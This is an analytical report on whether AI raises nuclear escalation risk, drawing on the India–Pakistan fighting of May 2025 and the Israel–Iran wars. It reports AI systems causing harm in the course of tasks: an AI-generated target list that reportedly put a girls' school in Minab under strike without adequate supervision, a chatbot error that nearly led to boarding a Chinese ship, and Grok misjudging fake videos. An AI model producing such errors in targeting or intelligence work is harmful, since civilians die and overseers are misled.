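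A government could also order a strike and blame the software, and a rival that believed this would mistake a deliberate attack for an accident and let it pass. After a few false excuses, rivals would stop believing true ones. Some Pakistani analysts still reject India's explanation for the BrahMos missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022, even though no autonomous system was involved.

Sometimes the defender can't tell who sent the drone. India flies Israeli-made Herons and Pakistan flies Turkish and Chinese models, so the type is often a clue. But Khan points out that launch sites may be hidden or contested, and that proxy groups make it harder still to identify the sender. She worries most about one side blaming the wrong sender for a drone while automated air defences are already responding. The resulting exchange could escalate further than either government wanted.

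Drones may also remove one cause of escalation, because they have no pilot to capture. After Pakistan shot down an Indian jet in February 2019 and held its pilot, Narendra Modi reportedly considered firing missiles if Pakistan did not return him. Pakistani officials said they would have replied "three times over". Lewis notes that accounts of the plan vary between six, nine and twelve missiles, and that Modi may have been bluffing. Had the aircraft been a drone, there would have been no prisoner to threaten a war over. Cheap uncrewed aircraft may cause more incidents while making each one easier to ignore. Khan's observation that cross-border drone incidents are now routine is consistent with both effects, but she thinks drones have made retaliation easier.

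### Forged evidence

A forgery can mislead a leader directly. A hoax call misled Pakistan's president in 2008 without any AI. Using AI to clone voices and fake satellite images makes such tricks easier and lets more people attempt them. Johnson imagines a third party trying to set two nuclear rivals against each other by spreading reports that missiles have left their garrison.

Forgeries can also change how leaders read genuine warning systems. In the example above, an alarm was right 9 percent of the time because only one track in 1,000 was an attack. An officer who has just heard a forged recording of an enemy general ordering a nuclear alert may think that one track in ten is now an attack. For that officer, the same alarm implies a 92 percent chance that missiles are on their way. Even a forgery that is soon exposed can have this effect if the officer believes it when the alarm sounds.

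AI could also affect leaders' decisions by misleading the public. Johnson's main South Asian example is the 2019 crisis, when doctored images spread on social media after the bombing in Kashmir, during an Indian election campaign. He argues that they inflamed demands for retaliation and brought India and Pakistan close to conflict, but he offers no evidence that India's government would have acted differently without them. The bombing and the election could explain the air strike by themselves. It is also hard to show that the forgeries of May 2025 changed any decisions, although it is much easier to count how many people saw them.

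Nazir and Imtiaz argue that a forgery can do harm without convincing anyone if it creates enough uncertainty that "caution feels like weakness". Forgeries can also discredit true messages. If a prime minister says on television that a missile launch was an accident, the other side may think the speech is fake. Governments can check many fakes quickly with their own satellites and intercepts, so the danger is greater for Pakistan, which has fewer of these than India.

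### True reports and bad decisions

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that accurate information can lead to disaster because of the way people judge risk. Better detection would not remove this danger. People's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, which Slovic and Lin call psychic numbing. Immediate goals, such as saving one's own troops, also crowd out vaguer ones, such as avoiding a ruined climate.

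In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to fighting on, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million.

Participants later saw both nuclear options side by side. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that the options people are shown affect which one they choose. A decision-support system that listed three nuclear strikes could therefore make the smallest look like restraint, even if every figure in the list were correct.

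The experiment is good evidence of numbing, but it doesn't test whether AI makes numbing worse. The participants used no AI, were not leaders and faced no danger of nuclear retaliation. Slovic and Lin argue that it does, because warnings, images and interpretations now arrive faster than people can absorb them, and people under pressure rely on what feels most urgent.

One of Chernavskikh and Palayer's hypothetical cases fits South Asia closely. An AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as hostile preparation. Pakistan's launchers have to leave their garrisons to survive an attack, so Indian software could detect the movement correctly without showing the reason for it. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe AI as good at solving puzzles and poor at resolving mysteries such as an opponent's intentions. Better sensors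 produce more facts that need interpreting, which is harder for rivals without agreed signals.

### Can better warning buy time?

Johnson thinks AI could also reduce false alarms, especially for countries without the satellites and radars the United States and Russia have. India and Pakistan are two such countries. In the worked example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9 to 50 percent. If a missile took five minutes to arrive, software that interpreted radar data in 10 seconds instead of 150 would give an Indian leader three minutes to decide instead of 40 seconds.

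The main disagreement is over what leaders would do with the three minutes. The chief executive of Digantara, an Indian company that works on missile detection, told The Week (2026) that early warning lets a nation move "from uncertainty to action". His company has a commercial interest in that claim, and some physicists fear that leaders would act on such a warning. In *When early warning is no warning* (2004), Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana argued that these systems have no significant use in South Asia and increase the danger of inadvertent nuclear war. They wanted India and Pakistan to agree not to install them.

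Whether faster warning is worth the risk of false alarms depends on the response. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) reports that American doctrine for regional missile warning accepts possible false alarms to gain time to alert people. That is sensible if they respond by taking shelter or readying interceptors, but it would be reckless if the response were a nuclear launch.

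In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), Johnson adds a less obvious objection borrowed from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to produce the same fear. Leaders who trusted their warning systems might likewise take bigger risks. This possibility is worth taking seriously, but it is not a finding, since Johnson illustrates the paper with invented scenarios of a war over Taiwan.

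Another reply is that armed forces won't hand important decisions to systems they don't trust. Horowitz gives this some weight, and the shortage of data from real nuclear crises gives planners a reason to hold back. The case of the Chinese ship weakens the reply, because an analyst used the chatbot without needing a general's approval, and different parts of the American military had different rules for checking its output. Errors can therefore enter through ordinary staff work even when armed forces are cautious about launch systems.

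Leaders can also wait, which is the best protection against all four dangers. A government gains little by launching within five minutes if enough of its weapons will survive to retaliate the next day. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that states that store warheads apart from their launchers take longer to fire, so they have more time to discover a mistake. Pakistan does this, and by most accounts India does too with many of its weapons.

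India and Pakistan began without nuclear weapons deployed for immediate launch, but that may change. India's Agni-P missile travels in a sealed canister, and The Express Tribune's *South Asia's missile madness and the way forward* says this lets crews keep the warhead attached and ready for use. The United States and the Soviet Union began the same way, as the Institute for Policy Studies points out, but later kept missiles on alert that could leave within minutes. If India and Pakistan follow them, their leaders will lose some of their freedom to wait in a crisis.

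## What did AI do in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025?

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and the Indian Army says it used AI heavily. The conflict offers the best chance yet to check whether the dangers described so far occur when two nuclear-armed states fight.

### What each military had

India has promoted military AI openly for years. In 2019 an executive order created a Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, and a Defence AI Project Agency to get the armed forces to adopt AI. The order came with steps to improve data management and build test beds and training programmes, according to Khan's commentary for APLN. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the army opened its own AI research centre in Bengaluru in December 2024.

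Pakistan has published less than India about its use of AI. Its air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2022, and its army's cyber command reportedly treats AI as a priority, according to an April 2026 commentary in South Asian Voices. Sources disagree on whether Pakistan used much AI in the fighting. The Jerusalem Post describes AI as having "a central and openly declared role on both sides", while *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* (Sareen, 2025) found no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used it widely in combat. Sareen's paper relies heavily on Indian press reports and official claims, but its finding on this point fits the thin public record better than the Post's description does.

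Pakistan may also have benefited from Chinese software. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) says Pakistan relied on China for satellite intelligence, targeting information and data processing. (Operation Sindoor is India's name for its campaign.) A senior Indian general said Pakistan was getting "live inputs from China". How much of that help involved AI is unknown.

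### Four days of fighting

The fullest early account is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which the political scientist Christopher Clary finished less than three weeks after the ceasefire. Later evidence has changed parts of it, as he expected.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, fifteen days after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Seven were in or near Kashmir. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the heartland of Pakistani Punjab, and India had not struck so deep there since 1971. India also fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time. To show restraint, it did not attack Pakistani military targets, including air defences, and it may have lost aircraft as a result. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six jets, and Clary found evidence for up to four. He found no sign that piloted aircraft from either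 side entered the other's airspace during the conflict.

On the night of 7–8 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones against about fifteen places in northern and western India. In the morning India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones and said it had knocked out a radar in Lahore. The two countries had never before used drones to do each other serious damage. India called its attack a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's military denied having launched the first raid, so the Indian attack looked unprovoked to the Pakistani public.

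Both sides repeated the pattern on a larger scale the next night, 9 May. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) cites an estimate that Pakistan sent more than 300 drones in the first big raid and about 600 in the second, many of them cheap decoys.

The American position also changed on 9 May. The day before, Vice President JD Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business". Around noon on 9 May, Washington time, he telephoned Narendra Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. American officials told CNN that alarming intelligence had prompted the call, without describing it. Clary suggests that Washington may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that the intelligence concerned an Indian BrahMos launch. The New York Times connected the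 American alarm to India's strike on the Nur Khan air base, but the strike came about five hours after Vance's call, so it can't have caused the initial alarm.

From about 2 a.m. on 10 May, India hit at least eleven sites, including air bases, radars and command centres. One was Nur Khan air base, next to Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, and the explosions woke people in Islamabad. Pakistan replied with larger attack drones and with conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles, which it had never before fired at India. Satellite images show damage at most of the Pakistani air bases that India named but no clear damage at Indian ones.

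At 7:30 a.m. Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. In the meantime Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, apparently persuaded Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, to seek a ceasefire. Clary thinks the nuclear announcement may have prompted their conversation, though the order of events is unclear.

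The two armies agreed to a ceasefire over their hotline at 3:30 p.m. Indian time. Donald Trump announced it about two hours later and credited American mediation, but India insisted that the agreement was bilateral. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, more than 50 of them in firing near the Line of Control.

### The 94 percent claim

In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the conflict, told reporters that the army had combined 23 applications to give commanders one picture of the battlefield. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), AI merged data from many sensors, assessed threats and reviewed the previous three hours of fighting. Another application forecast the weather over Pakistani territory so that long-range artillery could aim more precisely. Sahni said humans stayed involved in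 the decisions. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports that AI also shortened the army's "kill chain", the steps between spotting a target and hitting it.

Sahni also described a program that analyses electronic signals. The army trained it on 26 years of records of Pakistani emissions, including the frequencies, movements and unit of each piece of equipment. He said that with live data from drones, radars and satellites, the model could pinpoint where a gun or missile unit would be. The Tribune gives its accuracy as more than 94 percent. Rediff, covering the same briefing, quotes him as saying "over 90 per cent" in a passage about tracking Pakistani sensors and their units.

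Neither version explains what the percentage measures. Suppose Pakistan has 100 guns near the border. If the software names 50 positions and 47 contain a gun, 94 percent of its answers are right, but it has missed 53 guns. If it names 300 positions that include 94 of the guns, it has found 94 percent of the guns, but more than two-thirds of the positions are empty. A commander would use these two systems very differently. Sahni could also have meant that the software matched 94 percent of signals to the right unit, which would not by itself give artillery an exact aiming point.

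A gunner can use a location that is accurate to within 50 metres, but an error of five kilometres makes it useful mostly for directing a drone's search. The army may also have calculated the figure from old records rather than from the fighting, when Pakistani units had more reason to avoid transmitting.

Even if each strike had a 94 percent chance of having the right target, about three in 50 would hit something else. South Asian Voices points out that artillery, rocket and missile systems can look alike to sensors, so Pakistan could take a strike on the wrong launcher for an attack on its nuclear forces. But the claim does not show that India can reliably find nuclear missiles, because a program that learns from emissions has little data on a launcher that seldom transmits.

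The Indian Army could check the figure by comparing the software's predictions with drone footage and strike results, and Pakistan's army could compare it with where its guns were. Neither has published such a comparison, and South Asian Voices notes that secrecy rules out an outside audit. Satellite images of damaged air bases don't help verify the figure, because India has known for decades where those runways are.

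Other evidence suggests that India's systems worked less smoothly than Sahni claimed. Lalwani and colleagues, one of whom is a retired Indian Army colonel, write that slow networks and manual merging of data may have delayed India's military leaders. They quote another Indian colonel as saying that "data delays persisted, hindering threat detection and unified targeting". India also failed to track Pakistan's air force continuously. Sahni could still be right about one army program, because a tool could locate guns near the border well even if the links between the services were poor. But his briefing is weak evidence that AI gave India a clear view of Pakistan's forces.

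### How much did the drones decide for themselves?

India's Harpy-type drones can find and attack a radar by homing in on its signal, a form of autonomy that doesn't require modern AI. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025) describes several of India's Israeli-made drones as capable of autonomous reconnaissance and precision strikes, but it is not publicly known how much autonomy their operators allowed them in May 2025.

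The same problem arises with India's own Nagastra-1, which hovers until it attacks. According to a press digest from DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, it has a range of 30 kilometres and a parachute for recovery if it detects no target or the mission is called off. The option to call it off suggests that someone supervises the flight, but we can't tell from it whether a person or a program picks the target. Indian press reports describe most of Pakistan's early drones as basic models that cluttered radar screens and probed for air-defence sites.

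Analysts also disagree about how much India's attack drones achieved. Ladwig thinks they disabled some fixed radars and so helped India to strike deeper on 10 May. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of air-defence systems the drones neutralised almost negligible compared with the number launched. Both could be right, because Pakistani crews who feared a radar-hunting drone had a reason to switch their radars off, and even an undamaged radar can't guide a missile while it is off.

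Automation may have mattered more in defence. Ladwig's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor*, drawing on Peri (2025), describes how India's air-defence networks, including the army's Akashteer system, combined optical sensors, brief radar use, intercepted signals and civilian reports into a live picture of the sky. The drone raids seem to have been partly meant to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions, but the networks let many radars stay off. Upgraded older guns and jammers dealt with many of the small drones. The case for automation is stronger for giving gunners a shared picture than for deciding what to shoot.

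These defences probably helped limit the escalation. If several hundred drones had got through and killed soldiers at Indian bases, Modi would have faced much more pressure to retaliate heavily.

### Forgeries and ordinary falsehoods

AI-made forgeries circulated widely. McClafferty mentions fake videos and audio clips in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders admitted defeat. Interviewees from both countries told her that the number of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources were reliable. None of this shows that a leader believed or acted on a forgery. A fake admission of defeat seems less dangerous than a fake launch order, since it gives the other side no reason to fear an attack.

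Much of the false information did not depend on AI. Several Indian television channels broadcast false claims about the Indian campaign, according to RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*. The most alarming rumour was that India had bombed a suspected nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, and caused a radiation leak. Clary found little evidence for it beyond social media posts and unclear footage, and at least one of the videos was from 2015. India's air force denied the strike.

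The rumour of a radiation leak was false, but people who worried in May 2025 about strikes near nuclear storage may have had some reason to. Ladwig, writing nine months later, reports that satellite images confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha air bases, and that the complex near Sargodha is reputed to hold some of Pakistan's warheads. He sees no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons. Software that labelled every post about Sargodha as disinformation would also have misled its users.

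Official statements may have caused more confusion during the crisis than forgeries did. Pakistan denied its drone raids until the last night of the crisis. At about 1:45 a.m. on 10 May, its military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed in India's own territory, five of them in the city of Amritsar. Clary found no evidence that this happened.

### What the people who study these crises thought

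McClafferty used her 30 interviews to place the conflict in Bell and Macdonald's scheme, which sorts nuclear crises into four models.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have poor control |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong incentives to use nuclear weapons first** | Staircase: leaders climb step by step and may choose nuclear use | Firestorm: each side fears the other will strike first, and events outrun both |
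| **Weak incentives** | Stability–instability: nuclear war is unlikely, so leaders risk smaller fights | Brinkmanship: leaders compete in running a shared risk of losing control |

She concludes that May 2025 fits the stability–instability model, but with more violence than in earlier crises. Both sides generally saw escalation as controllable and nuclear first use as unattractive, which encouraged them to take bigger risks with conventional weapons. Most of the escalation was deliberate. A former Indian officer told her that if a country goes nuclear, "it is going to affect both sides equally badly".

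Another former Indian officer described the Nur Khan strike's closeness to a nuclear site as "in a sense a message" that India could reach any part of Pakistan. Former Indian officers also said that India had not meant it as an attack on nuclear facilities. McClafferty considers the strike the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis, because Pakistan could have read it as a threat to destroy its nuclear command. She sees elements of brinkmanship here and thinks future crises may involve more of it.

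Many Pakistani experts reject the stability–instability model altogether. They argue that Pakistan's nuclear posture exists to prevent conventional attacks, so it makes no sense to say it allows them. The interviewees also disagreed about how weak the incentives for nuclear first use were.

As in BASIC's earlier talks, the interviewees were judging their own governments. Both governments had claimed victory, which gave the interviewees a reason to remember events as well managed. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* urges caution about such claims for this reason. Clary agrees that both sides tried to calibrate their attacks, but thinks that by the morning of 10 May neither could have been sure "whose turn it was". The two sides were able to stop because neither wanted another round.

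McClafferty thinks new technology and shorter decision times made escalation harder to control. But she treats missiles, drones and other advanced systems together, so we can't tell from her study how much AI contributed.

### Did AI make the crisis more dangerous?

The records of Indian and Pakistani decisions remain secret, so the proposed mechanisms have to be tested mainly against timing and public statements.

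The pace of the fighting does not show that AI hurried leaders. India took fifteen days to answer the Pahalgam attack. After that, each side often struck within hours of the other's last attack, which gave leaders little time to find out what had happened. Faster targeting may have made this pace possible, but missiles and drones prepared in advance could have done so too. India's air operations chief gave a political reason for the strikes of 10 May, saying that after repeated drone attacks India's leaders decided it was time to send Pakistan a message. But Clary points out that Munir apparently agreed to seek a ceasefire before Pakistan could have assessed most of the damage from its own attacks. In that case, acting quickly on incomplete information helped to end the fighting.

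There is more evidence that Pakistan had reason to worry about its nuclear forces. The Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, has its offices in the same military cantonment as Nur Khan, a little over a kilometre from the base. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared further attacks on its command systems, though nobody outside India has confirmed this. But any such alarm would have come from accurate missiles aimed at buildings whose locations India already knew. Sahni did not describe the army's tracking software in public until five months later. Pakistani intelligence may have known of it earlier, but there is no public sign that it affected Pakistan's decisions in May. His claim is more likely to matter in the next crisis, when Pakistani planners will have to guess whether the 94 percent figure applies to their missile launchers.

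The two sides plainly misread each other. The clearest case is the Indian drone attack of 8 May, which India presented as a proportionate reply to a Pakistani drone raid and the Pakistani public saw as fresh aggression. Drones contributed to the confusion because they are easy to deny. Without a captured pilot to display, India had a harder time proving that the Pakistani raid had happened. Even Pakistanis who believed India might have thought that hitting Karachi and Lahore was a disproportionate response to raids on smaller cities. A human decision to deny the raid is enough to explain the confusion, regardless of the software on the drones.

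A second possible case comes from the final night. Clary offers two explanations for the false story that missiles had landed on Amritsar. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or it may have detected signs of an Indian attack and misinterpreted them. If the second explanation is right, this was a false or garbled warning at the worst moment of the crisis. Nothing published connects the episode to an AI system.

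Nuclear threats were also less prominent than in many earlier crises. Grare writes that India crossed none of Pakistan's stated red lines and that Pakistan sent no open signal that it might use nuclear weapons. The closest thing to such a signal was the brief report of a National Command Authority meeting. This counts against the idea that AI pushed the two countries towards nuclear war in 2025, but not conclusively, because governments can send signals that only intelligence agencies see. If Vance's call was a response to changes in Pakistan's arsenal, the nuclear side of the crisis was more serious than the public statements suggest.

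### What has changed since

After the conflict, the Indian military wanted more AI. It adopted an "AI roadmap", according to South Asian Voices, and the army is developing a single platform for its operational, intelligence, logistics and training software. At his October 2025 briefing, Sahni promised a military large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, within six months. During the conflict, the army had used only small language models to help collate and analyse data. A larger model could summarise reports faster, but it could also make the kind of error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026. Officers reading its summaries might have only hours to notice such an error.

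In February 2026, Pakistan's air force held an exercise, called Golden Eagle or Gold Eagle, that focused on AI-enabled operations. Khan reports in her APLN commentary that piloted aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions, and that the scenario included cyber operations and heavy signal interference. The jamming and drone raids of May 2025 had shown the Indian and Pakistani air forces how such a fight might look. The exercise is better evidence of what Pakistan's air force wants to be able to do than of what its equipment can do in combat.

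India's new sensors may matter more for nuclear stability than either of these projects. Lalwani and colleagues report that India has sped up a $3.2 billion programme for 52 military satellites, partly because it could not follow Pakistani aircraft continuously in 2025. India also plans to add six airborne early-warning aircraft and software that merges data automatically. It is buying these systems to fix weaknesses in conventional warfare, but satellites that pass over Pakistan more often would also make it easier to follow missile launchers after they leave their garrisons.

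## What does the fighting between Israel and Iran show?

Officials have said far more about AI in the wars against Iran than about AI in the fighting between India and Pakistan. These wars are evidence about preventive attack and about how enemies without direct channels signal to each other, but not about mutual nuclear deterrence, because only Israel has nuclear weapons.

### From proxy war to open war

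Israel and Iran fought for decades through armed groups, sabotage and assassination. In 2024 they began to strike each other's territory openly.

| When | What happened | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus. Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which shot down nearly all of them with its partners' help. Israel answered with a small strike near Isfahan. | Neither side went further |
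| October 2024 | Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles. Israel hit Iranian air defences and missile plants. | Iran did not reply |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. Iran fired missiles at Israel. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. | Truce mediated by the United States and Qatar |
| 28 February–8 April 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked together and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz. | Truce brokered by Pakistan |
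| June 2026 | Israel and Iran exchanged strikes for the first time since the truce. | Both sides halted |

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war in June 2026, but their truce collapsed on 8 July. Qatari mediators then carried proposals between them. In early November, while Iran was reviewing these proposals, American forces hit its air defences again, according to Associated Press' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026). Ben Ari's *US launches 'defensive' strike on Iran after aircraft comes under fire* (2026) relates that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was reportedly pressing Donald Trump for a broader campaign. On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled and both sides as still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring.

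### What the inspectors can no longer see

The best public measure of Iran's nuclear programme is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Enriching it further to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons is a short technical step. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency's rule of thumb is that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock could supply roughly ten bombs.

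The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it can't say how many Iran has. Iran declared a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day. A senior diplomat told Reuters in November 2026 that the plant's location and condition were still unknown.

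In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on the Iranian stockpile. In the quarter before the board's meeting in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

Iran still refuses normal inspections while it is under threat of attack. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, but a government that expects more bombing does have a reason to hide the location of its surviving equipment. That reason applies whether or not it is building a weapon, so Iran's refusal reveals little about its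 intentions.

### What the software did and what the spies did

Israel used AI to help choose targets for the war of June 2025. An intelligence officer involved in the work told the Associated Press that AI quickly sifted large amounts of data, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). The officer's job was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time.

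Much of the operation relied on older tradecraft. Israel's military and its foreign intelligence agency, the Mossad, prepared for at least three years. Agents smuggled small armed drones into Iran in vehicles and placed weapons near air-defence sites. Officials told ProPublica that commando attacks were pivotal because they allowed Israeli aircraft to fly repeated raids without a loss. Israeli hackers also sent Iran's top military leaders a fake message that drew them to a meeting in an underground bunker, which Israel then bombed. ProPublica does not mention AI in connection with that message, and someone with access to the right network could forge one without AI.

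By 2026 Israel had a new, classified AI platform for finding Iran's leaders, according to unnamed officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). It searches data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs for clues to where leaders are and how they behave. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli analyst of Iran and former intelligence officer, says AI let Israel use data that was "previously impossible to process".

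The killing of Khamenei on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to isolate the software's contribution. Israeli intelligence had followed his almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. The officials who described this did not say how much of it depended on the software. They were amazed that the group met above ground in central Tehran after talks had broken off and American forces had massed nearby. A few days later Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to be choosing Khamenei's successor, but they were meeting online. An Israeli official later said the strike was meant only to stop the meeting. The officials quoted in these accounts also benefit if Iranian leaders come to believe that Israel can find anyone.

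Sources are more open about the American system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, then suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. The system also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, which summarises reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, the system proposed hundreds of targets with exact coordinates, ranked them, and assessed the legal grounds for each strike.

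American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The opening day is a poor test of the software, though, because American and Israeli commanders had divided up targets in advance, and much of the result depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Exercises in 2023 and 2024 are a better test, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is strong evidence that the software saves labour, but it doesn't show that the targets were well chosen. Both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war.

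At least one American missile hit the wrong target, a girls' primary school in Minab, on 28 February. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary military finding that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. Both explanations could be true, because software that uses an outdated map can pass the error to a commander within seconds. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring spread in a similar way, but someone checked the source in time.

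Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, can reach preset coordinates with satellite and inertial navigation, which requires no machine learning. Israel's air defences are heavily automated, but that automation predates today's AI. Iron Dome, in service since 2011, calculates where rockets will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. If Israel's defences fired over Israel by mistake, they would waste an interceptor but would not attack Iran. They stopped nearly everything Iran fired in April 2024, which probably made it easier for Israel's leaders to choose a small reply.

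### Forged pictures of the war

Both governments used misleading images. BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reports that in June 2025 Iranian state media shared an AI-made picture of a downed F-35 jet, and the Israeli military posted old, unrelated footage of missile barrages. Users who asked Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, whether certain videos were genuine sometimes got the wrong answer. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that in 2026 Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which an AI-generated version of his voice called on Iranians in Farsi to take to the streets. Netanyahu doesn't speak Farsi, but the message was his, so Iran's government had no reason to dismiss it.

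Fake satellite images were newer. An Iranian news outlet posted one of a devastated American base in Qatar. An analysis carried by Dawn exposed it as fake by pointing to its gibberish coordinates and an invisible watermark that Google adds to AI images. At the same time, genuine images became harder to get. The satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay in releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder.

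Delays in receiving satellite images may matter more than fake images. Since its inspectors left, the IAEA has relied on commercial satellite images to observe damage at Natanz and other sites. In February 2026, such images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. A fake on social media is unlikely to mislead the agency, because it can get images directly from the satellite companies. But if images arrive two weeks late, trucks could empty a tunnel before anyone outside the large intelligence services noticed. Even a prompt, genuine image of the trucks would not show whether Iran was moving uranium to build a bomb or only to protect it from air strikes.

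### Does better targeting make preventive attack more tempting?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from acquiring a new capability. Israel fits Jung's argument that nuclear-armed states, which stand to lose if the bomb spreads, are especially likely to attack states that are developing nuclear weapons. It also bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Jung's data end in 2000, so modern AI did not create the pattern. States that seek the bomb tend to have dangerous enemies already, which makes it hard to tell how much a weapons programme, rather than the hostility behind it, raises the risk of attack.

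AI could still change a close decision about whether to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values delaying its rival's bomb at 100, gives an attack a 60 percent chance of success, and expects retaliation to do 70 worth of harm. The attack is worth 60 − 70 = −10, so the government holds back. Now suppose AI improves targeting, which raises the chance of success to 70 percent and, by destroying launchers and killing commanders, halves the expected harm from retaliation. The attack is now worth 70 − 35 = 35. Most of the change comes from the weaker retaliation. That is plausible for Iran because its main nuclear sites were buildings and tunnels at known locations, while its missile launchers and generals moved around.

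Israel's results in June 2025 show why this reasoning stops working once the rival has nuclear weapons. ProPublica's sources say Israel destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's missile launchers and half of its 3,000 ballistic missiles. That was a great success against conventional missiles, but the same 80 percent rate against the ten nuclear launchers in the earlier example would leave an 89 percent chance that at least one survived. Israel also had twelve days to hunt for launchers, while a nuclear-armed Iran could have fired on the first day. Targeting this good would make an attack much more attractive before a rival gets its first bomb but only a little more attractive afterwards, so it gives the stronger side a reason to act early.

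The record is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. AI-assisted work on the target list began in October 2024, and Netanyahu says he ordered the attack plans a month later. A better list could have encouraged him, or he could already have been moving towards war. Israel's air strikes that October had exposed the weakness of Iran's air defences, which would have tempted him even without AI. He had also argued for years that Israel needed to neutralise Iran's nuclear programme, and he said in public that Iran kept advancing its enrichment despite American diplomacy.

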